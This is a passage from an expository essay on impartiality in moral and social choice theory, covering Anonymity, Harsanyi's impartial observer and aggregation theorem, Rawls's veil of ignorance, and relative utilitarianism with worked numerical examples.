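For example, a parent who prefers (6, 6) to (1, 9) must also prefer (6, 6) to (9, 1). Sen called this condition "Anonymity" in 1984, and other writers have called it "Relative Anonymity" and "Qualitativeness".

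If there are finitely many people and the ranking is complete and transitive, Permutation Invariance implies Anonymity, even though it does not directly require the agent to be indifferent between any two outcomes.

To prove this, let $\sigma$ be the permutation that swaps two people's welfare levels and leaves everyone else's alone. Because the ranking is complete, either $w \succeq \sigma(w)$ or $\sigma(w) \succeq w$. Suppose that $w \succeq \sigma(w)$. Permutation Invariance lets us apply $\sigma$ to both sides:

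$$\sigma(w) \succeq \sigma(\sigma(w)) = w.$$

The last step holds because swapping the same two people twice restores the original profile. Each outcome is therefore at least as good as the other, so the agent is indifferent between them. If instead $\sigma(w) \succeq w$, applying $\sigma$ to both sides gives the same result.

Any permutation of finitely many people is a series of swaps. For example, we can turn (1, 2, 3) into (2, 3, 1) by swapping the first two people to get (2, 1, 3) and then swapping the last two. The agent is indifferent at every step, so by transitivity it is indifferent between the first profile and the last. Goodman and Lederman note a corresponding result for infinite populations, but only for permutations that move finitely many people.

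The parent who loves Phil more cannot satisfy Permutation Invariance. He prefers (1, 9) to (9, 1), and the condition would require him to hold the same preference after the sons are swapped in both outcomes, so he would also have to prefer (9, 1) to (1, 9).

The proof depends on completeness. Suppose an agent ranks one outcome above another when it is better for someone and worse for no one, treats identical profiles as equally good, and makes no other comparisons. Goodman and Lederman find this ranking intuitively impartial because it gives no individual special consideration. It satisfies Permutation Invariance but not Anonymity, since it does not compare (9, 1) with (1, 9) and so does not rank them as equally good.

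Having no ranking between two outcomes is different from being indifferent between them. An agent who is indifferent between (9, 1) and (1, 9) and accepts Strong Pareto must prefer (10, 1) to (1, 9), because (10, 1) raises the first person's welfare from the 9 they have in (9, 1). The agent with the incomplete ranking still has no preference between (10, 1) and (1, 9). So an agent can have no favourites and still violate Anonymity, provided it leaves some outcomes unranked.

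### Saving one person or five

The philosopher John Taurek considered a lifeguard who can save either one drowning person or five others, but not all six. He denied that different people's goods add up to an overall good. He argued that the lifeguard would show everyone equal respect by tossing a coin, which gives each person a 50 per cent chance of rescue. Saving the five without a toss would give the one person no chance.

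Anonymity and Strong Pareto imply that saving the five has the better outcome, without adding up welfare across people. In the lists below, 1 means that a person survives and 0 that they drown, and the one person comes first. Saving the one leads to (1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0). This is exactly as good as (0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0), in which only one of the five survives, by Anonymity. Strong Pareto implies that (0, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1) is better than (0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0), because four more people survive and nobody fares worse. Saving the five therefore has a better outcome than saving the one, by transitivity.

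Taurek could avoid this conclusion by denying that the ranking of outcomes is complete. He could say that saving one stranger is neither better than, worse than, nor exactly as good as saving another. Goodman and Lederman think that such a ranking leaves too many outcomes unranked relative to each other, and their objection applies to the lifeguard's case. If each person has either a high or a low welfare level, their example of an incomplete ranking never places an outcome where many people have the high level above one where only one person, who is not among them, has it.

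Someone less radical than Taurek could accept that saving the five has the better outcome and still tell the lifeguard to toss a coin, because fairness to the one person also matters. This view is consistent with both conditions, since they rank outcomes but do not determine how to choose between them.

The same reasoning applies more generally when we arrange the welfare levels in each profile from lowest to highest. If one profile then has at least as much welfare as the other in every position, and more in at least one, Anonymity and Strong Pareto imply that it is better. For example, (17, 4) is better than (3, 16), even though the second person does much worse in it, because 4 is more than 3 and 17 is more than 16.

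### Why the conditions do not determine one ranking

Anonymity and Strong Pareto do not determine how (10, 10) ranks against (4, 17). The worst-off person does better in (10, 10), but the best-off person does better in (4, 17). Three rankings that satisfy all three conditions differ on this pair.

| Ranking | (10, 10) | (4, 17) | Preferred profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of welfare | 20 | 21 | (4, 17) |
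| Sum of square roots of welfare | 6.32 | 6.12 | (10, 10) |
| Leximin | worst-off person has 10 | worst-off person has 4 | (10, 10) |

*Leximin* compares the worst-off people first. If they are equally well off, it compares the second worst-off, and so on. Unlike maximin, it therefore ranks (4, 17) above (4, 5) and satisfies Strong Pareto.

Leximin has no utility function if welfare can be any real number. For every number $x$, the utilities of $(x, x+1)$ and $(x, x+2)$ would have to be the ends of an interval, and no two of these intervals could overlap. There would then be as many intervals as real numbers, but only countably many non-overlapping intervals fit on the number line. For leximin, the conditions therefore have to apply directly to the ranking.

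Going from (10, 10) to (4, 17) takes 6 units of welfare from the first person and gives 7 to the second. Every unit counts equally in the sum of welfare, so the sum rises by 1. The sum of square roots falls, because square roots rise more slowly at higher levels. The first person's square root drops by 1.16, while the second person's rises by only 0.96. Under leximin, the first person's loss is decisive, however much the second person gains.

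All three rankings are impartial between the two people, since swapping them changes nothing. Whether they all give everyone's good equal weight depends on what "equal weight" means. Hooker defines equal concern as treating benefits and harms of the same size as equally important, whoever receives them. If "whoever" covers both badly off and well-off people, only the sum meets this definition. But if it means only that people's names do not matter, leximin and the sum of square roots meet it too. Anonymity and Strong Pareto express this weaker reading, so they do not commit a positively impartial agent to utilitarianism.

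The disagreement between the sum and the sum of square roots may also be about how to measure welfare. If the square root of each number were the correct measure, a utilitarian would add the square roots and prefer (10, 10). So we have to know how much welfare the numbers 4, 10 and 17 stand for before we can say that the two rankings reflect different moral views. Leximin avoids this problem because it only compares levels, and taking square roots does not change their order.

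### Restricting the permutations

Anonymity requires indifference to every permutation. If we require indifference only to some permutations, our choice of permutations determines whose identity must not matter. Choosing the permutations is a formal way of choosing the group towards which an agent is impartial, on Gert's definition.

An agent that gives its own welfare ten times the weight of anyone else's is still impartial among everyone else, because it is indifferent to any permutation of welfare levels that leaves its own unchanged. Similarly, a racist may be indifferent to swapping the welfare levels of two people of the same race but not of two people of different races.

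If an agent is indifferent to every swap between Ann and Ben and to every swap between Ben and Cal, it must also be indifferent to every swap between Ann and Cal. If their welfare levels are $(a, b, c)$, swapping Ann and Ben gives $(b, a, c)$, swapping Ben and Cal then gives $(b, c, a)$, and swapping Ann and Ben again gives $(c, b, a)$, which is the original profile with Ann and Cal swapped. So a man who is impartial in this sense between his brother and his neighbour, and between his neighbour and a stranger, must also be impartial between his brother and the stranger.

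Swaps therefore divide people into classes whose members are interchangeable, but they do not determine how much weight one class gets relative to another. A government could treat citizens as interchangeable with each other, and foreigners as interchangeable with each other, while giving a foreigner's welfare a hundredth of the weight of a citizen's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the question of who belongs in the group the Inclusion Problem, and describes societies whose full members treat each other impartially but give much less consideration to minorities, immigrants or colonial subjects. The problem is probably harder to notice under what Sen calls closed impartiality, where only members of the group take part in the assessment.

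It also matters what a permutation moves. Anonymity reassigns welfare levels while each person keeps their race, sex and relationships. If two people instead exchanged all their characteristics along with their welfare, the outcomes before and after would differ only in which of them had which name. The racist would be indifferent to this exchange, because members of the favoured race would have the same welfare as before. He passes this test, like the weakest version of universalizability, because his principle refers to races and not names. He violates Anonymity because its permutations can move welfare from one race to another, and he is not indifferent to that.

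Because Anonymity keeps relationships in place, it is stricter than negative impartiality may seem to require. Feminist critics such as Susan Moller Okin objected that Rawls's theory pays little attention to injustice within families. Suppose one of these critics compares two outcomes for two married couples. In the first, both members of one couple have welfare 9 and both members of the other have 1. In the second, one spouse in each couple has 9 and the other has 1. Both outcomes contain the same welfare levels, so Anonymity requires indifference between them. But the critic may prefer the first because she objects to inequality within a marriage, even though she favours none of the four people.

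She could defend her preference by saying that this inequality lowers the worse-off spouses' welfare below 1, so that the profiles would no longer be permutations of each other. If the numbers are already correct, she has to reject full Anonymity. She can still accept a restricted version that requires indifference when two spouses swap welfare levels with each other, or when one couple as a whole swaps levels with the other.

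Restricted permutations also fit Hooker's manager, who pays workers by their output. She is indifferent to swapping the pay of two equally productive workers but not to swapping the pay of a productive worker and an idle one. Formally, she treats output the way the racist treats race. We need a moral argument to explain why output is a good reason for paying people differently and race is not.

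## Harsanyi's impartial observer and choice without knowing who one is

Anonymity and Strong Pareto leave open whether (10, 10) is better than (4, 17). The economists William Vickrey, in 1945, and John Harsanyi, in 1953, independently proposed a thought experiment that seems to answer such questions. Someone has to join one of these two societies without knowing which of its two members she will be. If the numbers are her utilities and she thinks she is equally likely to be either person, her expected utility is 10 in the first society and 10.5 in the second, so she chooses (4, 17).

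### From disregarding to not knowing

An impartial judge knows who the litigants are but disregards it. Vickrey and Harsanyi instead assume an observer who does not know who she will be, as Mongin (2001) points out in *The Impartial Observer Theorem of Social Ethics*. Such an observer cannot favour herself, however selfish she is. This turns a question about morality into one about choice under risk, for which von Neumann and Morgenstern had published their theory in 1944. Most economists thought the theory had little or no relevance to judgements about social welfare, and Harsanyi wanted to prove them wrong.

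In Vickrey's one-paragraph version, a person ranks income distributions as if he were choosing an economy to join, with an "equal chance of landing in the shoes of each member of it". In 1960 Vickrey described a prospective immigrant who compares several communities without knowing what income he would have in any of them.

Vickrey's immigrant keeps his own tastes, including his attitude to risk. If his utility is the square root of his income, he prefers incomes of (10, 10) to (4, 17), while a bolder immigrant, whose utility equals his income, prefers (4, 17). Vickrey reached a single ranking only by assuming that everyone has the same attitude to risk, an assumption that the economist Prasanta Pattanaik found hard to accept.

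Mongin's deeper objection is that the immigrant relies too much on his own preferences to make a moral judgement. An ascetic immigrant, for example, would see little wrong with a poor community, however much its members hated being poor.

Harsanyi's 1953 paper hardly differed from Vickrey's on this point, but a footnote he added in 1955 departed from it. His observer imagines having each person's tastes as well as their circumstances, and judges each position by the tastes of whoever holds it. She therefore doesn't know her own preferences or her income.

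### Deriving the average

Harsanyi's observer needs preferences over pairs $(x, j)$, which stand for living in social state $x$ in the position of person $j$, with $j$'s tastes. Theorists call a ranking of such pairs an *extended preference*. Forming one can require difficult comparisons, such as Sen's example of whether it is worse to eat pork as a devout Muslim or beef as a devout Hindu.

The derivation of the *impartial observer theorem* has three steps, each with its own assumption. Let there be $n$ people.

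1. *Equal Chance.* For each state $x$, let $L_x$ be the lottery that gives the observer a probability of $1/n$ of each of the pairs $(x, 1), \dots, (x, n)$. She judges $x$ to be morally at least as good as $y$ exactly when she finds $L_x$ at least as good as $L_y$.
2. *Expected utility.* Her extended preferences satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, so she has a utility function $v$ for which
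$$v(L_x) = \frac{1}{n}\,v(x, 1) + \dots + \frac{1}{n}\,v(x, n).$$
3. *Acceptance.* When she compares $(x, j)$ with $(y, j)$, she agrees with person $j$'s own preference between $x$ and $y$. For each person $j$, the numbers $v(x, j)$ therefore represent $j$'s own preferences, and we can write them as $u_j(x)$.

The observer's moral ranking is then represented by

$$W(x) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{j=1}^{n} u_j(x).$$

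The sum comes from expected utility and the equal weights from Equal Chance. Acceptance ensures that each person's utility counts in that person's favour. Since the number of people is fixed, ranking states by average utility gives the same order as ranking them by total utility.

In the heirloom case, the observer might assign 9 to being the son who gets it, 1 to being the son who doesn't, and 6 to being either son after a sale. The average is 5 if either son gets the heirloom and 6 if the parent sells it, so she favours the sale.

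These numbers describe how she would gamble between the positions. Fleurbaey, Salles and Weymark explain in *Justice, Political Liberalism, and Utilitarianism* that Harsanyi obtains interpersonal comparisons this way. To compare Bill's gain with Phil's, the observer compares her own prospects. Someone who shares Arrow's doubts could reply that she has no basis for preferring one prospect to another, because she would first have to know how being Bill compares with being Phil.

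### One average or many

The formula contains the utilities of one particular observer. Other observers reach the same ranking only if they have the same extended preferences. Mongin makes this a separate assumption, *Uniformity*, and notes that Harsanyi's formal statement of 1977 leaves it out. Without Uniformity, all that follows is what Mongin calls the "Many Impartial Observers" theorem, in which each observer $i$ has her own average:

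$$W_i(x) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{j=1}^{n} u_{ij}(x).$$

Here $u_{ij}$ represents person $j$'s preferences on observer $i$'s scale. In the following example, two observers compare states $x$ and $y$ for the same two people.

| Observer | Being person 1 in $x$ | Being person 2 in $x$ | Average for $x$ | Being either person in $y$ | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 2 | 5 | 4 | $x$ |
| B | 5 | 2 | 3.5 | 4 | $y$ |

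Both observers satisfy Acceptance, because they agree that person 1 prefers $x$ and person 2 prefers $y$. But A would choose $x$ if the chance of being person 1 were more than one in three, whereas B would need it to be more than two in three. Under Equal Chance it is one in two, so A judges $x$ better and B judges $y$ better, even though neither observer favours either person.

Harsanyi thought that enough knowledge would remove such disagreements. He supposed that psychological laws determine how satisfied someone would be in a given situation, given the causes of their preferences, such as upbringing or wealth. Observers who knew these laws would all assign the same utilities, though he admitted that nobody has such knowledge. This approach also avoids the puzzle of whether an observer who fully adopted Bill's outlook would still be the one making the choice, because she can work out how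 satisfied Bill would be without adopting his outlook.

Mongin replies that observers who make the same predictions may still have different preferences. He adapts a fable by La Fontaine about a rich, worried banker and a poor, lighthearted shoemaker. The two men could understand both lives perfectly, and might even agree on how satisfied each of them is, but each could still prefer the other's life.

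This objection succeeds unless Harsanyi adds that everyone should prefer the life with more satisfaction. That is a claim about what makes a life good, and a banker who cares more about achievement than satisfaction could reject it. Mongin considers starting from objective facts about well-being instead. All observers could then agree, but the formula would no longer follow from their preferences.

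### Rawls's veil of ignorance

Rawls also asks what people would choose without knowing who they are, in what he calls the *original position*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the parties are self-interested and know a good deal about history and the world. Behind their "veil of ignorance", they do not know who they are, what they value in life or what their society is like. They choose only the most general principles of justice for a society, whereas Harsanyi sought a basis for morality as a whole.

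Rawls's account has several parties and Harsanyi's has only one observer, but this makes little difference. As Brian Barry and others have noted, Rawls's parties all have the same information and objectives, so one person could make the choice for them.

The important difference between Harsanyi and Rawls concerns probability. Harsanyi inferred equal chances from complete ignorance, applying Laplace's "principle of insufficient reason". Rawls answered in 1971 that the parties have no objective grounds for thinking they are equally likely to be anybody. A well-known difficulty with Laplace's principle is that the result depends on how we divide up the possibilities. A party who knows only that her society has landlords and tenants might give each class a probability of one half. If she counted people instead, the probability of being a landlord would depend on how many landlords there are,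 which the veil may hide from her.

Rawls also thought that maximizing expected utility would lead people to gamble with the most basic institutions of their society. For example, an observer might have to choose whether a society should enslave one person in a hundred. She assigns 0 to being a slave and 100 to living in the society without slavery. If slavery raised everyone else's utility to 101, the average would be 99.99 and she would reject it. If it raised their utility to 102, the average would be 100.98 and she would accept it.

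Rawls's parties would not take this gamble, because they have no basis for estimating their chances and would not risk a basic standard of living in the hope of doing better. They therefore secure equal liberties first, then fair equality of opportunity, and then the best possible prospects for the worst-off group, measured in *primary goods* such as income, wealth, opportunities and self-respect.

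### Harsanyi's reply and the maximin rule

Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the maximin principle serve as a basis for morality*, argues that maximin leads to absurd decisions. Someone who followed it in daily life could never cross a road to reach a better job, because the worst outcome of crossing is being run over. Harsanyi says that if the parties maximise expected utility instead, they arrive at a highly satisfactory theory of morality in the utilitarian tradition.

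Maximin also seems extreme when we apply it to societies. It ranks (5, 5) above (4, 1000). A party who used probabilities would agree only if she thought her chance of being the second person was less than 1 in 996.

But Rawls (1974), in *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, distinguishes maximin as a criterion for fair distribution from maximin as a rule for choice under uncertainty, and he wanted to defend the criterion without relying on the rule. If he succeeds, the absurdity of never crossing roads does not count against the criterion. But he then could not use ignorance behind the veil to support it either, and would need other reasons for protecting the worst off. The example of (4, 1000) remains a problem for Rawls, because it concerns distribution directly.

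In a later chapter of the book that Fleurbaey and colleagues edited, Harsanyi objects that maximin, which gives absolute priority to the worst off, could lead to extreme redistribution and possibly civil war. The editors reply that economists have often used maximin to work out optimal taxes without such extreme results, because the effect of taxes on incentives protects the interests of the rich to some extent. They add that this does not rule out extreme consequences from other policies.

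Someone who rejects equal probabilities need not accept maximin. *The Harsanyi-Rawls Debate* (2021) lists four criteria for decisions without probabilities: Laplace's principle, maximin, Hurwicz's criterion and Savage's *minimax regret*. Hurwicz's criterion balances the best possible result against the worst. Minimax regret minimises the largest amount by which one's choice could turn out worse than another option.

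Minimax regret does not even guarantee Anonymity. The profiles (1, 2, 3) and (2, 3, 1) are permutations of each other. Someone who chooses the first loses at most 1 compared with the second, whichever person she turns out to be. If she chooses the second and turns out to be the third person, she loses 2 compared with the first, so minimax regret ranks the first profile higher. A person who is completely ignorant of her identity can therefore still fail to be negatively impartial, depending on how she deals with her ignorance.

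*Rawls versus utilitarianism in the light of political liberalism* finds "an interesting standoff" between Rawls and utilitarianism. It concludes that the argument for maximin is not compelling, but also that simple addition is only one of many functions we might be morally required to maximise.

### Unequal chances

Mongin considers a position between Harsanyi's and Rawls's, on which the observer uses probabilities but need not make them equal. Many *Bayesians*, who treat probabilities as degrees of belief, think people may start from whatever probabilities they happen to have. Mongin shows how to infer an observer's probabilities from her preferences. Her moral ranking is then a weighted sum, in which each person's weight is the observer's probability of being that person.

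For example, suppose an observer believes she has a 10/11 probability of being person 1 and a 1/11 probability of being person 2. She ranks profiles exactly as an agent would who gives person 1's welfare ten times as much weight as person 2's. Like Harsanyi's observer, she does not know who she is, but she violates Anonymity.

We could exclude her by insisting that equal chances express equal treatment. Mongin does not object to equal treatment as a moral idea, but he points out that Harsanyi's argument would then assume the equal weights it was meant to establish. If we choose equal chances because people matter equally, the lottery is a vivid way of describing impartiality, but it gives us no reason to be impartial.

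Objective probabilities do not solve the problem. An observer might estimate how often the causes of each person's preferences occur in the population, but Mongin sees no reason to expect the answer to be the same for everyone.

### Whether the average measures welfare

Even if the chances are equal and all observers have the same extended preferences, the average may not be an average of welfare. The economist John Roemer argues this in *Harsanyi's Impartial Observer Is Not a Utilitarian*, a chapter in the collection by Fleurbaey and colleagues. He imagines two people, Alicia and Bogdan, who care only about their own welfare. If either receives a sum of money for certain, their welfare is the square root of that sum. They agree that a unit of welfare is worth the same in either life.

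Both of them enjoy gambling. Their welfare from a lottery is the square root of its average prize, so an even chance of 100 or nothing gives them a welfare of about 7.1. Getting 100 for certain would give them 10 and getting nothing would give them 0, which average only 5. They always prefer the lottery with the higher average prize, so the amount of money can serve as their von Neumann–Morgenstern utility.

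Acceptance requires the observer to adopt these preferences. If she gives Alicia and Bogdan equal weight, she will rank distributions between them by total money, so she will prefer giving 100 to Alicia and nothing to Bogdan over giving 36 to each. But average welfare is 5 in the first case and 6 in the second, so a utilitarian would prefer the second.

Harsanyi could object that winning 100 in an exciting gamble is a different outcome from simply receiving 100, and that the utilities should reflect the excitement. This objection may work against the example of Alicia and Bogdan, but Roemer's general point does not depend on excitement. The axioms require only that the expected value of *some* utility function represents people's choices between lotteries, and this function need not measure how well their lives go. The same dispute arises over Harsanyi's aggregation theorem, even though it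 does not use a lottery over identities.

Roemer does not accuse the observer of partiality. With equal weights, the rankings by money and by welfare both treat Alicia and Bogdan as interchangeable and place an outcome higher when either has more money. Someone could accept the ranking by money as an account of justice, provided they did not call it utilitarian.

### When the probabilities of events are unknown

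*Impartial Evaluation under Ambiguity* (Bradley 2022) studies an evaluator who knows who everybody is but may not know how likely different events are. Decision theorists call it *ambiguity* when someone lacks the evidence to form precise probabilities. Bradley builds on Harsanyi's 1955 argument, which has no lottery over identities, so he introduces impartiality by requiring Anonymity among the outcomes within each possible state of the world.

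His second condition, *State Dominance*, is that one prospect is at least as good as another if its outcome is at least as good in every state. Suppose the parent tosses a coin for the heirloom, so that the profile is (9, 1) if it lands heads and (1, 9) if it lands tails. Giving the heirloom to Bill leads to (9, 1) either way. By Anonymity, the two options have equally good outcomes in each state, so by State Dominance they are equally good. The coin toss has no value for this evaluator unless its fairness affects the sons' welfare. Taurek, who wanted the lifeguard to toss a coin because it gives everyone a chance, could not accept both conditions as a full account of how to treat people.

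Bradley adds a weak requirement of benevolence, which allows for concern about equality. His assumptions about rationality are weak enough to fit all the main theories of choice under uncertainty, including those that permit caution when probabilities are unknown. Together, however, the conditions rule out such caution. They also rule out differences between people in how good a given uncertain prospect is for them, and require the ranking to be *separable*, meaning that the parts two prospects share do not affect how they compare.

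Maximin is not separable. Under maximin, raising the first person's welfare from 4 to 5 improves (4, 10) but not (4, 1), so whether the change is an improvement depends on the second person, whose welfare stays the same. The sum of square roots is separable because each person's welfare contributes to it independently. Bradley's evaluator may therefore still be able to give extra weight to the badly off, but not by following maximin or by appealing to caution about unknown probabilities.

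According to Bradley, we must either accept these restrictions or give up one of the weak requirements of rationality or benevolence. His result makes it harder to argue that an impartial evaluator who knows who everyone is should protect the worst off simply because the future is uncertain. It does not directly refute Rawls, because Rawls's parties do not know who they are.

### Prudence or concern for others

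Harsanyi described his observer as sympathetic as well as impartial. Mongin thinks the observer mainly needs *empathy*, the ability to understand another person's situation. Empathy does not imply benevolence, since a historian can use it simply to explain what someone did. The observer is sympathetic only in the limited sense that Acceptance makes some of her preferences agree with other people's.

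Without Acceptance, an observer who does not know who they are could lack even this limited sympathy. They could be indifferent to people, like the agent that cares only about paperclips, or hostile to them, like the agent that wants everyone to suffer.

A self-interested observer has a reason to satisfy Acceptance, because she may turn out to be any of these people, with that person's tastes. Her ranking then gives positive and equal weight to everyone's utility. We cannot tell from her ranking alone whether she is self-interested or cares about others for their own sake.

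Prudence and concern for others differ when the lottery leaves someone out. If the observer is certain to be a human citizen, prudence gives her no reason to consider foreigners or animals, whereas an observer who cared about them would want to know why they were excluded.

Prudence also stops being a reason for impartiality once people know who they are. A slave owner can admit that he would have voted against slavery if he had been at risk of becoming a slave, but point out that he isn't. To persuade him, we would have to explain why he should be guided by what he would have chosen without knowing who he was. If we say that the slaves' lives matter as much as his own, we appeal to the equal concern that the thought experiment was supposed to justify.

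## Adding up individual utilities with equal weights

Harsanyi also had an argument for adding up utilities that doesn't require anyone to imagine not knowing who they are. In *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955), he considered how a group's preferences must relate to its members' preferences if both are coherent. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, remark that Mill, Sidgwick and Hare all argued for utilitarianism but took the summing for granted.

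### The aggregation theorem

Suppose that $n$ people each rank all the lotteries over some finite set of options, and that a planner ranks the same lotteries on behalf of the group. The *aggregation theorem* has two premises:

- The preferences of each person, and those of the planner, satisfy expected utility theory.
- *Pareto indifference*: if every person is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the planner.

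Let $u_1, \dots, u_n$ be von Neumann–Morgenstern utility functions for the people and $u_0$ one for the planner. The theorem says that there are weights $w_1, \dots, w_n$ and a constant $c$ such that, for every lottery $p$,

$$u_0(p) = w_1 u_1(p) + \dots + w_n u_n(p) + c.$$

The proof starts from the list of everyone's utilities for a lottery $p$, $(u_1(p), \dots, u_n(p))$. If two lotteries have the same list, everyone is indifferent between them, so by Pareto indifference the planner is too. Her utility therefore depends only on the list.

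Suppose a coin toss decides between lotteries $p$ and $q$. By expected utility theory, each person's utility from the toss is halfway between their utilities from $p$ and $q$, and the same is true of the planner. So whenever one list of people's utilities lies halfway between two others, the planner's utility for that list is halfway between her utilities for the other two. The same reasoning works for any other probabilities, so her utility has no curvature as a function of the $n$ individual utilities. It must therefore be a weighted sum of them plus a constant.

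According to *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026), Harsanyi's proof contains a mistake, which led later writers to produce various other proofs. Karni and Weymark (2024), in *Impartiality and relative utilitarianism*, note that Harsanyi tacitly assumed *Independent Prospects*, the condition that for each person there are two lotteries that everyone else is indifferent between but that person is not. The theorem holds without this condition, but the weights may then not be unique. For example, if two people have the same utility function, giving them weights of 1 and 3 produces the same ranking as giving each a weight of 2.

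*On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) proves that if a planner satisfies Pareto indifference only approximately, her utility is still approximately a weighted sum of individual utilities.

The theorem excludes some rankings that satisfy Anonymity and Strong Pareto when there is no risk. Suppose a planner adds up the square roots of two people's utilities. She compares a guaranteed outcome of (8, 8) with a coin toss between (16, 16) and (0, 0). Both people are indifferent, because each has an expected utility of 8 either way. But the planner assigns 5.66 to the guaranteed outcome and 4 to the toss, so she violates Pareto indifference. She could add up the square roots of people's *expected* utilities instead, which would make her indifferent here, but then her own preferences would no longer satisfy expected utility theory.

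### What the theorem leaves open

The two premises don't require the weights to be equal, or even positive. A planner who wants everyone to suffer can satisfy both with a weight of −1 for each person, and a planner who doesn't care about people can satisfy them with weights of 0. If we also require Strong Pareto for lotteries, the weights can be chosen to be positive, but a planner who gives Bill a weight of 10 and Phil a weight of 1 still meets every requirement.

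Anonymity would exclude anyone who weights Bill's and Phil's utilities unequally. It requires indifference between (9, 1) and (1, 9), so $9w_1 + w_2 = w_1 + 9w_2$, and therefore $w_1 = w_2$. But this step assumes that a utility of 9 means the same for Bill as for Phil, and nothing in the theorem supports that assumption.

Like the agent that counted itself tenfold, a planner with weights of 10 and 1 could be giving everyone equal weight on a different scale. Any sum with positive weights becomes an equally weighted sum if each person's utility is rescaled appropriately. For equal weights to be meaningful, we have to add both impartiality and an interpersonal comparison of utility to the theorem's assumptions.

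### Choosing a scale for Ann and Bob

Suppose Ann and Bob must choose between options $a$, $b$ and $c$. Ann's utilities are 100, 60 and 0, and Bob's are 0, 5 and 10. One common way to *normalise* utilities is to assign 0 to each person's worst option and 1 to their best. Another is to divide each person's utilities by their standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the utilities are.

| | $a$ | $b$ | $c$ | Best option |
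|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann's utility | 100 | 60 | 0 | $a$ |
| Bob's utility | 0 | 5 | 10 | $c$ |
| Sum of raw utilities | 100 | 65 | 10 | $a$ |
| Ann, scaled from 0 to 1 | 1 | 0.6 | 0 | $a$ |
| Bob, scaled from 0 to 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | $c$ |
| Sum of utilities scaled from 0 to 1 | 1 | 1.1 | 1 | $b$ |
| Sum after dividing by standard deviations | 2.43 | 2.68 | 2.45 | $b$ |

Option $a$ has the highest raw sum because Ann's utilities are larger. Scaling each person's utilities to run from 0 to 1 makes Ann's gain from getting $a$ instead of $c$ count as much as Bob's loss, so $a$ and $c$ tie and the compromise has the highest sum.

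Part of the ranking does not depend on the scale. Ann prefers $b$ to an even chance of $a$ or $c$ (60 against 50), and Bob is indifferent. By Strong Pareto, the planner must then prefer $b$ to this gamble, so $b$ can never be the worst option. But with both people's utilities scaled from 0 to 1, $b$ is the best option only if Ann has between about 45 and 56 per cent of the total weight.

One practical reason for normalising, given in *Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities* (2019), is that it prevents people from overshadowing others by reporting extremely high utilities. If Ann exaggerated and reported utilities of 1,000, 600 and 0, her scaled utilities would stay the same.

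This reason assumes that the large numbers do not measure anything real. Suppose they count units of happiness. Ng, in *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, defends interpersonal comparisons, which many economists reject, using the nineteenth-century economist Francis Edgeworth's idea of a just perceivable increment of happiness. If Ann's best option is a hundred such increments above her worst, and Bob's is only ten above his, a utilitarian who cares about happiness should use the raw sums and choose $a$. Normalising would make each of Bob's increments count ten times as much as one of Ann's. However, the raw sums give more influence to people who feel more, or who notice finer differences in how they feel.

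Normalising also makes the choice depend on options that nobody wants. Suppose we add a fourth option, $d$, with a utility of −100 for Ann and 0 for Bob. Ann likes it least of all, and Bob likes it no better than $a$. On Ann's new scale, $a$ is still 1, but $b$ rises to 0.8 and $c$ to 0.5. The sums are now 1 for $a$, 1.3 for $b$, 1.5 for $c$ and 0 for $d$, so the planner switches from $b$ to $c$. Adding $d$ therefore leaves Ann with the worst of her original options. *Quantifying Inefficiency* (2024) credits Arrow with noticing this sensitivity in 1951.

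We could avoid such reversals by fixing one long list of options in advance. But someone would still have to decide how terrible the worst option on the list should be, and this decision would affect how much each person's everyday preferences count.

### Karni and Weymark's impartiality axiom

*Relative utilitarianism* ranks options by the sum of individual utilities, each scaled from 0 to 1. Karni and Weymark derive it by adding one axiom to Harsanyi's premises.

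They measure how strongly someone prefers one lottery to another by using that person's best and worst options. Ann is indifferent between $b$ and a gamble with a 60 per cent chance of her best option, $a$, and a 40 per cent chance of her worst, $c$, so $b$ has a value of 0.6 for her. More generally, person $i$ is indifferent between $p$ and a gamble that gives their best option with probability $\phi_i(p)$ and their worst option otherwise. The strength of $i$'s preference for $p$ over $q$ is $\phi_i(p) - \phi_i(q)$. The value $\phi_i(p)$ equals $i$'s utility for $p$, scaled from 0 to 1.

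The *Impartiality* axiom applies when exactly two people disagree about two lotteries and everyone else is indifferent. If the two people's opposing preferences are equally strong, the planner must also be indifferent.

Ann prefers $a$ to $c$ with strength 1, and Bob prefers $c$ to $a$ with strength 1, so the planner must be indifferent between $a$ and $c$. By the aggregation theorem, she maximises $w_A \phi_A + w_B \phi_B$, which equals $w_A$ for $a$ and $w_B$ for $c$, so $w_A = w_B$.

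In larger groups, Karni and Weymark must show that every pair of people has such an evenly matched conflict. By Independent Prospects, two lotteries matter only to Ann and another two matter only to Bob. Ann prefers an even mixture of her preferred lottery and the one Bob likes less to an even mixture of the other two. Bob has the opposite preference, and everyone else is indifferent. If Ann's preference is stronger, we can weaken it by mixing her preferred lottery with her less preferred one until the strengths match. The weights of any two people must therefore be equal.

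Karni and Weymark show that one set of individual preferences is enough to establish equal weights, provided we can also compare how strong those preferences are. Philippe Mongin and Claude d'Aspremont had claimed that equal weights require a condition that connects the planner's rankings for different sets of individual preferences, for example that her ranking stays the same when two people exchange preferences.

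The axiom doesn't require equal weights without their particular measure of strength. Suppose a planner believes that the difference between Ann's best and worst options is twice as large as the difference between Bob's. She can accept that equally strong claims cancel out and still give Ann twice Bob's weight on the scale from 0 to 1. The totals are then 2 for $a$, 1.7 for $b$ and 1 for $c$.

Karni and Weymark acknowledge that their measure rests on a normative judgement, and that it treats people as having equal capacities for well-being even if they don't. They quote the economist Lionel Robbins, who thought the assumption of equal capacity rests on "ethical principle rather than scientific demonstration". This principle is attractive for a government that can't measure how strongly its citizens feel and doesn't want to reward those who claim to feel most. It is much less attractive when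 the stakes obviously differ. If the only question for Ann is whether she keeps her leg, and for Bob whether he gets tea or coffee, relative utilitarianism gives their preferences equal weight.

### Whether expected utility measures welfare

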